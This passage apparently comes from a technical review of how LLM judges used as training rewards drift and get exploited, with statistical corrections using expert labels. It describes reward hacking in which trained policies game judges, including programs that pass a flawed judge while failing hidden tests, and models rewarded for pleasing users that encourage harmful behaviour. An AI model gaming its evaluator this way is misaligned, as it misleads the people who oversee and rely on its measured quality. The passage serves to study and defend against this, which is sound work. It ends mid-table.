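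Training can push a policy towards this worst case, because a commit-first judge rewards agreement with its own answer even when that answer is wrong. If the judge always gives the same answer to a given question, a policy that copies the judge's answers scores 100% with a true accuracy of 93%, while a perfect policy scores 93%. The judge then ranks the less accurate policy higher, a reversal that Dorner and colleagues proved possible.

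Training on majority votes has produced a similar failure. The policy answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match a wrong majority. That protection can disappear as training makes the answers more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a policy trained this way eventually gave nearly the same final answer whatever the question. Unlike in Zhou's method, the vote changes along with the policy, but in both cases a wrong answer earns a reward by matching another wrong answer.

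How much the policy's and judge's errors overlap depends on the models and the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Errors can overlap even when a judge doesn't favour its own work. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, much of the apparent favouritism remained. Uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of it. A different judge of the same ability may therefore not help much if it finds the same questions hard.

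A judge's own solutions are also least reliable on hard problems, which are the ones a good policy still misses. The rise in FPR that Gupta and Joshi cited comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had an FPR of 32% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on answers from Qwen3-32B. Stronger models made fewer obvious slips, and their wrong solutions were more consistent. On hard mathematics problems, more capable judges were barely better than less capable ones. The judges often wrote their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

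The benefit of answering first depends on whether the judge can do the task. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave judges their own answers as references. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

Zhou found a similar threshold when using judges to select the best of 16 programs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first cut the gap between the judge's score and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

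### A frontier judge that preserved its own mistake

Frontier models can have the same problem on easy tasks. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. Each run had 12 rounds of eight programs. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, and the two highest-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests of whether it was correct.

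One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs gamed the judge in one run and 93 did in another. The winning program merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge gave it a perfect score and quoted the faulty line as a reason. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no programs gamed it in either run.

Committing first made things worse on a second task, which was to read durations written as text. The number of gamed programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed inputs and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs ended with exactly the same pass rate as the judge's solution, even though their average score was 0.99. In the other run, the pass rate recovered to 96%.

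As an easy check in advance, Gozel suggests having the judge solve the tasks and marking its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, so the check would have given a warning there. The result was less clear for the interval task, which Opus solved only once in three attempts even though committing first worked in both runs. The judge may have been lucky in the solution it committed to. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times and, with ordinary judging, accepted only four gamed programs. The study covers just four small tasks, two of which were too easy to exploit. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

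Few developers use the remedy by default. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation packages and found none in which the judge commits to its own answer before seeing the one it is grading. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem while it can see that answer. In Zhou's test, a judge given a similar instruction to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

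## Correcting the judge with a sample of true labels

A developer can correct the training judge's scores by having experts label some of the trained policy's outputs. The judge still scores thousands of outputs, and the labels measure how far off its average score is. Making a judge answer first doesn't help when it gets the same problems wrong as the policy, and adding judges helps little when they share their mistakes, but correcting the scores with labels works even then. This is the strongest defence of circular scoring, because it also works if the policy has become better than the judge or learned to exploit it. However, the labels must be right, and using the judge often reduces the number of labels needed by less than developers might hope.

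### How the correction works

The standard method is prediction-powered inference. After training:

1. The policy answers a large set of new prompts, and the judge scores the answers.
2. Experts label a small random sample of the policy's answers, which the judge also scores.
3. The developer corrects the judge's average using the labelled sample:

estimate = mean judge score on the many outputs + mean of (label − judge score) on the few

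The judge's scores enter the estimate once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average they cancel and leave only the labels. This holds whatever the judge's error rates are, even if training has changed them.

Suppose 60% of a trained policy's outputs are good. The judge wrongly accepts 13% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 2%, so its acceptance rate is 0.60 + 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.71. In the labelled sample, the true label minus the judge's score is −1 for each wrongly accepted output, +1 for each wrongly rejected one and 0 for the rest. Adding the average difference, about −0.11, to 0.71 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.60.

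The estimate still varies from sample to sample. With 10,000 judge scores and 200 labels, its standard error is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.11²) / 200) ≈ 0.027

With the 200 labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035, and reaching 0.027 without the judge would take about 340 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample, so scoring another million outputs with the judge would barely reduce it.

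With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = mean label + λ × (judge's mean on the many − judge's mean on the few)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ, the estimate is never noisier than one based on the labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.73, and it lowers the standard error to 0.025. Without the judge, the developer would need about 380 labels instead of 200 to get the same standard error.

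Showing that the policy improved requires labels for the starting model too. Suppose 50% of the starting model's outputs are good, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 2%, giving a score of 0.53. During training, the judge's score rises by 18 points, while true quality rises by 10. With 200 labels for each model and λ set to 1, the corrected improvement centres on 10 points, with a standard error of 3.3. That is enough to show that the policy improved, but a true gain of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

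### Labels collected before training

Many developers already have labels from checking the judge before training. These labels can't measure error drift, however many there are. In the example, they would show that the judge's average is 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from the trained policy's 0.71 gives 0.68, which is still 8 points too high.

Other corrections make different assumptions, which Lee and colleagues describe in terms of what must stay the same between the labelled outputs and the outputs under test. The table shows the results of applying three corrections, using labels for the starting model only, to two trained policies that both have a true quality of 0.60. The judge's error rates are the same as before training for the first policy but have drifted as in the example for the second.

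| Correction | What must stay the same | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Add the average of label − score | The judge's average error | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Use the share of accepted and of rejected outputs that are good | Both of those shares | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Solve for quality using the judge's TPR and FPR | The TPR and FPR | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Lee and colleagues recommend the last method. It is exactly right when the policy has improved and the judge's error rates have stayed the same, but in this example it is the least accurate method when those rates have drifted. They describe it as robust to a shift between the labelled data and the test data, by which they mean a change in the share of good outputs while the judge's behaviour on good and bad outputs stays fixed. Assuming fixed behaviour may be reasonable when one judge scores a series of models that never trained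 against it.

If the labels come from a random sample of the trained policy's outputs, all three corrections centre on 0.60, or very close to it if the sample is reasonably large.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes learning a correction to the judge's scores from one policy's labelled outputs, then checking it on a small labelled sample from every other policy. If the corrected scores are wrong on average in that sample, the developer should relearn the correction or make no claim about absolute quality.

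The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. A correction learned from a base policy also worked for a near-copy of it, a "premium" model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a policy designed to be unhelpful, whose true average was 0.31 below the corrected score, and the audit detected this failure. But GPT-5 supplied the "true" labels, and none of the five policies had been trained against the judge. The unhelpful policy's failure was also easy to detect because the error was so large.

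A small audit can easily miss the error that an old correction leaves in the score. In the running example, the old correction leaves the score 8 points too high. An audit with 50 labels would detect that only about a third of the time at the 5% significance level. An audit with 200 labels would detect it about 86% of the time, but a developer with 200 fresh labels can use them to correct the score directly.

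Fresh labels also stop being a fair test of the judge once the developer has used them to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that revise themselves using a judge's scores, describes a judge that had been overfitted to ten labelled cases during tuning. Its agreement with those cases was therefore a poor guide to its errors on others.

### Judges that go out of date

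As the rubric experiments suggested, a judge can become less accurate on a stronger model's answers even without optimization. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in judges fine-tuned on labelled answers. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and divided nine models into two groups. The four weaker models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

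The researchers trained judges from three base models with three training methods. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the drop came from outdated training data and not only from stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot.

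The retrained judges did about as well on the older answers as the original judges had, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Updating an old judge with new answers, instead of training one from scratch, also worked fairly well. But nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10 points. A developer who validates a judge on questions from its training data will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

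A drop of a few points in a judge's accuracy can be as large as the improvement a developer wants to measure. A policy trained against the judge may also exploit its errors, and a labelled sample from the final policy measures the combined effect.

### Why a high agreement rate isn't enough

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. In the running example, the judge agrees with the labels on 85% of the trained policy's outputs but still overestimates the policy's score by 11 points. An agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction (see the opening section). Dorner and colleagues conclude that, even if r is the same for every model, the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them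 reliably would require agreement above 99% on each of them.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of labels needed, either. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time, and the judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge and the labels agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers, and the judge's average score equals the policy's true accuracy. But the judge's verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so they can't replace any labels. The developer also can't know that the average is right without labelling enough answers to measure quality directly.

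Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting balanced agreement instead, which is the average of the share of good outputs the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs it rejects. The judge that accepts at random gets 0.5, and the judge in the running example gets 0.82. Unlike plain agreement, balanced agreement puts both a lower and an upper limit on how many labels the judge can save, if the developer also knows roughly how good the policy is. In the running example, the limits are 40% and 64%.

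Low agreement with the true labels can be harmless for ranking. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The judge picked the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet it preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly. Its mistakes did not depend on which model it was grading, so they lowered every score in a similar way.

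Real judges did much worse, even though they were more accurate. The researchers used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of which are right, as the answer key. They then graded Claude Sonnet and simulated models made by correcting a few of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. This is close to the case in which Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order. Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, also got the order badly wrong when it graded the ten best real models on a public leaderboard. Correcting each model's score with its own labels removes this problem on average, but there must be enough labels to distinguish models that are close together.

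### No more than half the labels

The number of labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. If the developer can run the judge on unlimited outputs, the best correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², so the developer needs that fraction fewer labels for the same precision. In the running example, ρ² is 0.48, which means 48% fewer labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more if it picks the outputs to label at random and uses only the judge's accept-or-reject verdicts.

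They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the policy's true accuracy. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

The reason is easiest to see when the policy and the judge are both nearly always right. Suppose a small share e of the policy's answers are wrong. The judge is no more accurate, so at least a share e of its verdicts are wrong too. In the best case for the developer, that share is exactly e and the judge's only mistakes are rejecting good answers. Every accepted answer is then good, and the rejected answers make up a share 2e of the total, half of them good and half bad.

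- Before the judge's verdict, a label has a variance of e(1 − e), which is close to e when e is small.
- After the verdict, accepted answers have no variance left. Each rejected answer is a coin toss with a variance of 1/4, which contributes 2e × 1/4 = e/2 overall.

About half the uncertainty remains, and only true labels can remove it. The full proof shows that no other way of distributing the judge's mistakes does better.

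Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and a developer wants to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. Without a judge, the developer would need 900 true labels. The best possible judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time would reduce this to 500, and a typical judge with the same agreement rate would reduce it less.

The limit is much tighter for a policy that has fully overtaken its judge, meaning that it is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, such a judge can save at most one label in nine. Its only errors are rejecting the policy's correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong and accepting the policy's answers to questions they both get wrong.

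A more accurate judge can further reduce the number of true labels needed. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, its scores can reduce that number by at most a factor of 2/ε. To manage with a tenth of the labels, a developer would need a judge that makes no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the policy. The benefit therefore depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy. It fades during training because the policy's mistakes become rarer, while error drift can make the judge's more common, and both changes raise ε.

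The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is substantially easier than producing one, because the judge can then be more accurate at checking than the policy is at answering. The limit also leaves some room for improvement through better sampling, such as labelling more outputs from subjects where the judge is less reliable.

### How much judges saved on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU by grading models against the judge's own answers instead of the answer key, then calculating how much the judge could increase the effective number of true labels. With a factor of two, 100 true labels combined with the judge's grades would give as precise an estimate as 200 true labels alone. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two even when the judge was better than the model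 it graded, as when GPT-4 graded Llama-3-70B.

For MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the labels were expert votes on which of two responses was better, and GPT-4 was the judge. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest of the tested models judged the weakest.

Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat. When Llama-3.1-405B gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of choosing one, the factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge, and stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is better than the judge. When calculated separately for each of the 57 subjects, the factor never exceeded two with GPT-4 judging two stronger models, but it did in six subjects with Claude judging GPT-4.

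These models are old now, but replacing both the judge and the policy with better models wouldn't remove the limit, because the theorem depends on how the two compare. Dorner and colleagues add that earlier applications of the method rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

Some corrections can give worse estimates than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with averaging the same number of human labels. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so it ignores their direct evidence about quality. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the correction can't be better than averaging unless that accuracy exceeds about 85%. At 90%, it is better only for policies whose true score is between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to be better,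 though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging is easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Fewer labels in exchange for stronger assumptions

The limit of one half applies to unbiased methods, so a slightly biased method may need fewer labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the policy's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, keeping the latter within set bounds. This prevents a small, unlucky sample of labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

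The bounds come from the labels. If the judge accepted 45 of 50 good outputs, its true-positive rate is probably near 0.9, and the method restricts its estimate to a range that has about a 75% chance of containing the true rate. More labels narrow the range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. A version that treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

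Shen and colleagues label outputs from the model they are evaluating, so they don't assume that the judge's error rates stayed the same through training. The method would lose that advantage if a developer took the bounds on those rates from an earlier policy. They prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, a mistake in the rate at which the judge rejects good outputs does the most damage, because most outputs are good. As future work, they propose transferring error rates from tasks with many labels to tasks with few, which would again raise the question of whether those rates still hold.

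Other methods calibrate the judge so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs it rates at 80% are good. Such a judge is right on average for the outputs used to calibrate it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which tries to calibrate the judge within groups of outputs as well as overall, warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. Training can create such a group if the policy learns a way of writing that the starting model almost never used. Calibration on the starting model's outputs then provides hardly any information about how the judge rates that writing.

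### When the labels are unreliable

All these methods treat the labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that human annotators either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. That assumption is nearly harmless for school mathematics, where there is an answer key, but it is the weakest point of the defence for most tasks that need a learned judge.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies to respond safely to harmful requests. The reward on these requests was 1 minus the probability that the response was harmful, as estimated by Jev, a commercial judge. The main danger was a confident miss, the researchers' term for a harmful response that Jev confidently passes as safe. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

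Two reference judges tracked these misses during training. In the main run, with a Llama policy, 1.48% of responses to harmful requests were initially passed with confidence by Jev but labeled harmful by the first reference judge, Qwen3Guard. That share fell to 0.54%. By this measure, training against Jev made the policy safer without causing Jev to miss more harmful responses.

The form of the reward also mattered. When the researchers converted Jev's probability into a pass or fail reward, the same measure rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in another, although the trained model still scored better than the starting model on a standard safety benchmark. The measure also rose in both runs when scored by the second reference judge.

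Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that had used the probability as the reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. The reference judges had overstated the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. If the human labels are right, a developer who relied on a second judge would have greatly overestimated how much harm remained.

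But the two annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 20% of responses harmful, they will agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.21 means that they agree on about 75%. Kappa might have been higher on a random sample of outputs, because the researchers selected responses according to the judges' verdicts, and the annotators disagreed most about those that Qwen3Guard had flagged, which are also the responses the correction depends on.

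The size of the blind spot therefore depends on how the researchers settle disagreements between annotators. The share of harmful responses was 13.3% by the final label, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so raises the share to 33.3%. The annotators never both labeled a confident miss harmful, so requiring them to agree lowers it to 0%. The interval around 13.3% accounts only for random variation in which responses were sampled, not for the choice of how to settle disagreements.

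Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful according to the final labels. Two more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, flagged only one of the ten. They may share Jev's blind spot, or some of the ten may not be clearly harmful. The researchers suggest that the blind spot covers borderline cases that people also find unclear.

Some labelling errors do less damage than others. In the running example, suppose the annotators label a random 10% of outputs wrongly. The corrected score centres on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 instead of 0.60. The starting model's score stays at 0.50, so a true improvement of 10 points appears as 8, which is too small but in the right direction. The judge's verdicts also match the noisy labels less closely, so using it can save at most 30% of the labels instead of 48%.

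Errors that the annotators share with the judge do more harm. Suppose the annotators are rushed, and polished writing leads them to accept a quarter of the bad outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. The trained policy's corrected score then centres on about 0.63 and the starting model's on about 0.51. The improvement appears to be 12 points instead of 10 because the labels contain part of the judge's error drift. A larger sample would reduce the standard error but not this bias, so the wrong figure would look more certain.

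Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the policy, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, the same limit as for a weak judge. A developer can still use these cheaper annotators, but has to correct their labels with a smaller sample from experts.

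Updating the correction costs much less when the judge changes than when the policy does. A label describes an output, so it remains valid for any judge that scores the same output. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version. A newly trained policy produces new outputs, which people have to label.

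Developers can reduce the problem by having at least two people label each output without seeing the judge's verdict, and by choosing the rule for disagreements before labelling starts. They can also calculate the corrected score under both a strict rule and a lenient one. If annotators disagree about 10% of the trained policy's outputs, the two scores will be 10 points apart, which is as large as the whole improvement in the example. If the improvement appears under only one rule, more labels won't help until the developer defines a good output more clearly.

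## How published training runs justify using one judge twice

Expert labels on the trained policy's outputs are the most direct evidence of how far its training judge has drifted. Five papers from 2026 relied mainly on other evidence, such as new test questions, a judge from another company or human checks on a judge used only for evaluation. Two of them also reported their training judge's scores as a main result.

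### The same judge on new questions

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each answer against a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. On held-out test questions, the same judge gave the original model 26.1%, a version fine-tuned on example answers 41.8%, and the policy trained against the judge 71.7%. The paper also used the judge's scores on held-out questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

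Their main defence is that the judge has more information than the policy. The judge gets the source passage and the rubric, while the policy gets only the question, so they argue that grading should be much easier than answering, as it is for an examiner with an answer key. This is reasonable for claims that the passage covers. But the passage doesn't help the judge catch false statements about things it doesn't mention, and no criterion has a negative weight. A response can therefore include such statements without losing points unless a criterion happens to rule them out.

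Other safeguards make the judge steadier but not more accurate. The researchers ran it at a low temperature, which reduces random variation, and gave no reward when its output was malformed. They also note that a rubric averages out noise. With eight equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the total has an eighth of the variance of one criterion. They acknowledge that systematic errors don't average out, and those are the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

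Bhattarai and colleagues call held-out validation the main check that the gains aren't confined to the training prompts, and say they haven't measured agreement with people or other judges. They concede that held-out scores can't rule out reward hacking specific to this judge. The check would have caught memorized answers, but not an exploit that works on any question.

The outside evidence comes from four benchmarks with answer keys. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, which contains competition problems. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it rose from 25.2% to 33.9%, and on GPQA's hardest subset from 24.2% to 32.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so the model did no better than guessing before this training, and some of the gain may come from giving answers in the expected format.

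These results suggest that training helped, at least in the one run reported, but they can't confirm a gain of 45.6 points on the rubrics. They also don't support the paper's claim that the trained policy approaches GPT-OSS-120B and beats several larger models on the rubric test, because the policy was the only model in that ranking that had trained against the judge.

### An outside judge that missed the largest gains

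*RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, scored whether each explanation implied the correct option. A second model, the verifier, rated the explanation's quality. The researchers combined the two scores to choose pairs of better and worse explanations for training, then used the same NLI model to report their main results.

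They list circular evaluation as a limitation and offer three reasons for thinking it less serious. The training signal also included the verifier, one version of it rejected explanations that didn't cover the correct answer, and GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in training, compared some of the models' outputs. But GPT-4o-mini never judged the final LLaMA-2 model, which had the largest NLI gains. The NLI scores below are for one of the biology tests, and each model is compared with its own fine-tuned starting point:

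| Trained model | NLI score, before → after | GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, final method | 0.056 → 0.321 | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2, trained on the verifier alone | 0.056 → 0.291 | 31% |
| Qwen3, final method | 0.196 → 0.182 | 95% |

The outside judge contradicts the NLI score in both rows where they can be compared. Bao and colleagues attribute the 31% to GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers. They give the same explanation for a third comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers to the Qwen3 model's 95% of the time. They may be right, but then the Qwen3 model's 95% win rate over its starting point isn't clear evidence of quality either.

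The rejection rule doesn't support the LLaMA-2 result, because the researchers trained that model with a version of the training signal that left the rule out. The only remaining evidence is the verifier's rating of the model, which fell in four of the five subject tests.

The second row offers some support for the NLI gains. The model in that row was trained without rewards from the NLI model, yet its score rose almost as much as the final model's, so most of the rise is probably not due to exploiting the NLI model's quirks. The higher score could still be misleading, because an explanation that simply restates the correct option will imply it. In the paper's example, where the score rises from 0.001 to 0.943, the better explanation repeats the correct option almost word for word. Bao and colleagues suggest checking the results with a larger NLI model. This would expose mistakes peculiar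 to the small one, but a larger model should also accept a restated answer, since the implication is valid.

### Separate judges and what they measured

The headline results in the other three papers came from judges that had not supplied the reward. In *MedAD-R1*, the training judge received the medical image and answered five yes-or-no questions about the policy's reasoning, such as whether the image supported it. The policy earned this part of the reward only if its final answer was correct. The evaluation panel received the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the image or the policy's answer, and inferred which option the reasoning supported. The reasoning counted as consistent if the majority's inference matched the policy's answer.

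According to the paper, this measurement is not circular because the panel shares no model with the training judge. Giving the panel a different task matters as much as using different models, since a response that merely pleases the training judge may not lead the panel to the right option. But the panel never sees the image, so it can't detect when a response invents a finding. A policy can also score well by naming its answer in the reasoning.

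The labels supplied with the source images give more convincing evidence. Accuracy against these labels was 92.8% when the policy was rewarded only for correct answers, and 95.1% when the judge's reward was added. Consistency also rose, from 93.7% to 97.3%. Training against the judge therefore helped the policy reach correct diagnoses, whatever weaknesses the judge has in assessing explanations.

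Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied how rewards for pleasing users can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour. They trained 11 models in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, general advice and political questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how strongly each response encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, endorsed the user's views.

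The study used a separate judge explicitly to avoid circular evaluation. Scoring with the training judge would also have measured the wrong thing, since a user who wants an excuse to start smoking may be delighted with harmful advice.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. A much larger Qwen model judged the conversations during training. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the headline scores, rating the trained model's caregiving quality at 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model and 0.74 for the best rival training method.

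The policy and training judge were both Qwen models, so the policy might still have learned a style that Qwen judges happen to score highly. To test this, Song and colleagues had the final policy hold ten conversations in each of 200 held-out scenarios. The training judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored all 2,000 conversations using the same instructions. The rank correlation between their overall scores was 0.91, and the average absolute difference was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the policy is unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family.

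Such cross-family re-scoring needs no human labels and can cover thousands of outputs. It would have caught a large exploit that worked only on Qwen judges, but not one that also worked on DeepSeek, and earlier experiments showed that such exploits exist. Song and colleagues reviewed the 200 conversations with the largest differences and found that most were ambiguous, for example over whether an occasional "dear" was condescending to the patient. The Qwen judge was slightly more lenient about this, which is a small bias in the direction the test was meant to detect.

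Changing the judge also doesn't change the simulated patient, which was used in both training and testing. The simulator's visible distress and resistance supplied part of the reward, so the policy could have learned to calm it in ways that wouldn't calm a real patient. Any judge would then read a transcript in which the patient becomes calmer. Human annotators checked 300 of the simulator's turns and agreed with its distress level 78.6% of the time, but no real patients took part.

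### Agreement on order and on level

A rank correlation shows whether two judges put outputs in the same order, but not whether their scores are too high or too low. If three responses deserve scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a judge gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the rank correlation with the correct scores is perfect even though every score is 0.3 too high. A policy could produce this pattern by using the same trick to raise its score in every response.

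The difference of 0.05 reported by Song and colleagues is therefore more informative about inflation than the correlation of 0.91. If two judges' scores differ by 0.05 on average, ignoring direction, their mean scores can differ by at most 0.05. The Qwen judge could have overrated the final policy by at most 0.05 relative to DeepSeek, though both judges could have overrated it by more.

The safety results leave more doubt about how often the policy commits violations. The two judges disagreed about whether a serious violation had occurred in 47 of the 2,000 conversations, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.87. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the chance disagreement must be about 0.0235/0.13 = 0.18. Two judges that each flag a share p of conversations would disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of them, so p is about 0.10. But Claude found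 violations in only 2.1% of the same policy's conversations in the main evaluation. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, two judges that almost always agreed found violations about five times as often as Claude did for the headline figure.

When comparing systems, the right thing to check is whether the judge orders them correctly, and Song and colleagues checked this with people. Ten annotators, six of them caregivers, compared the final policy's responses with those of other systems. Claude's scores matched the human majority's verdict on 81.3% of 400 pairs, counting ties as a possible verdict, and favoured the opposite system on only 6%. This supports the paper's ranking of systems much better than the DeepSeek check, because that included only one system.

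Eshuijs and colleagues show most clearly that a judge can agree with people on the order of responses but not on the level of the scores. The three authors rated 150 responses without knowing which model wrote them, at what point in training, or how the judge had scored them. They then compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, and did the same for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for the judge and 0.82 for a person. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave the general-advice responses an average harm rating of 2.5, compared with 3.3 from the human raters. For the therapy chatbot, the averages were 1.7 and 2.1.

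The researchers therefore use the judge only to track relative changes and warn against treating its scores as measures of safety. They add that a constant error would cancel in their main measure, which subtracts the harm rating for users who want a balanced response from that for users who want encouragement or agreement. Their check can't establish that the error is constant, because only eight of the 150 responses were to users who want a balanced response. The error probably isn't constant, since a judge has little room to underrate a response that is already near the bottom of the scale. The judge would then understate the difference between the two groups, making the evidence of selective harm somewhat conservative.

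Eshuijs and colleagues also compared their judges with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,300 responses. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how well a response discouraged harmful behaviour or stayed politically neutral had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Claude's, but only 16% were within one point of Claude's on a ten-point scale. For the training judge's predictions of user satisfaction, the figures were 0.57 and 12%. Reporting only the correlations would have hidden most of the disagreement about how high the scores should be.

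### Which policy's outputs were checked

A claim of improvement depends on the judge's errors before and after training, but several of the checks covered only one of these:

| Work | Outside evidence | Outputs it covered |
|---|---|---|
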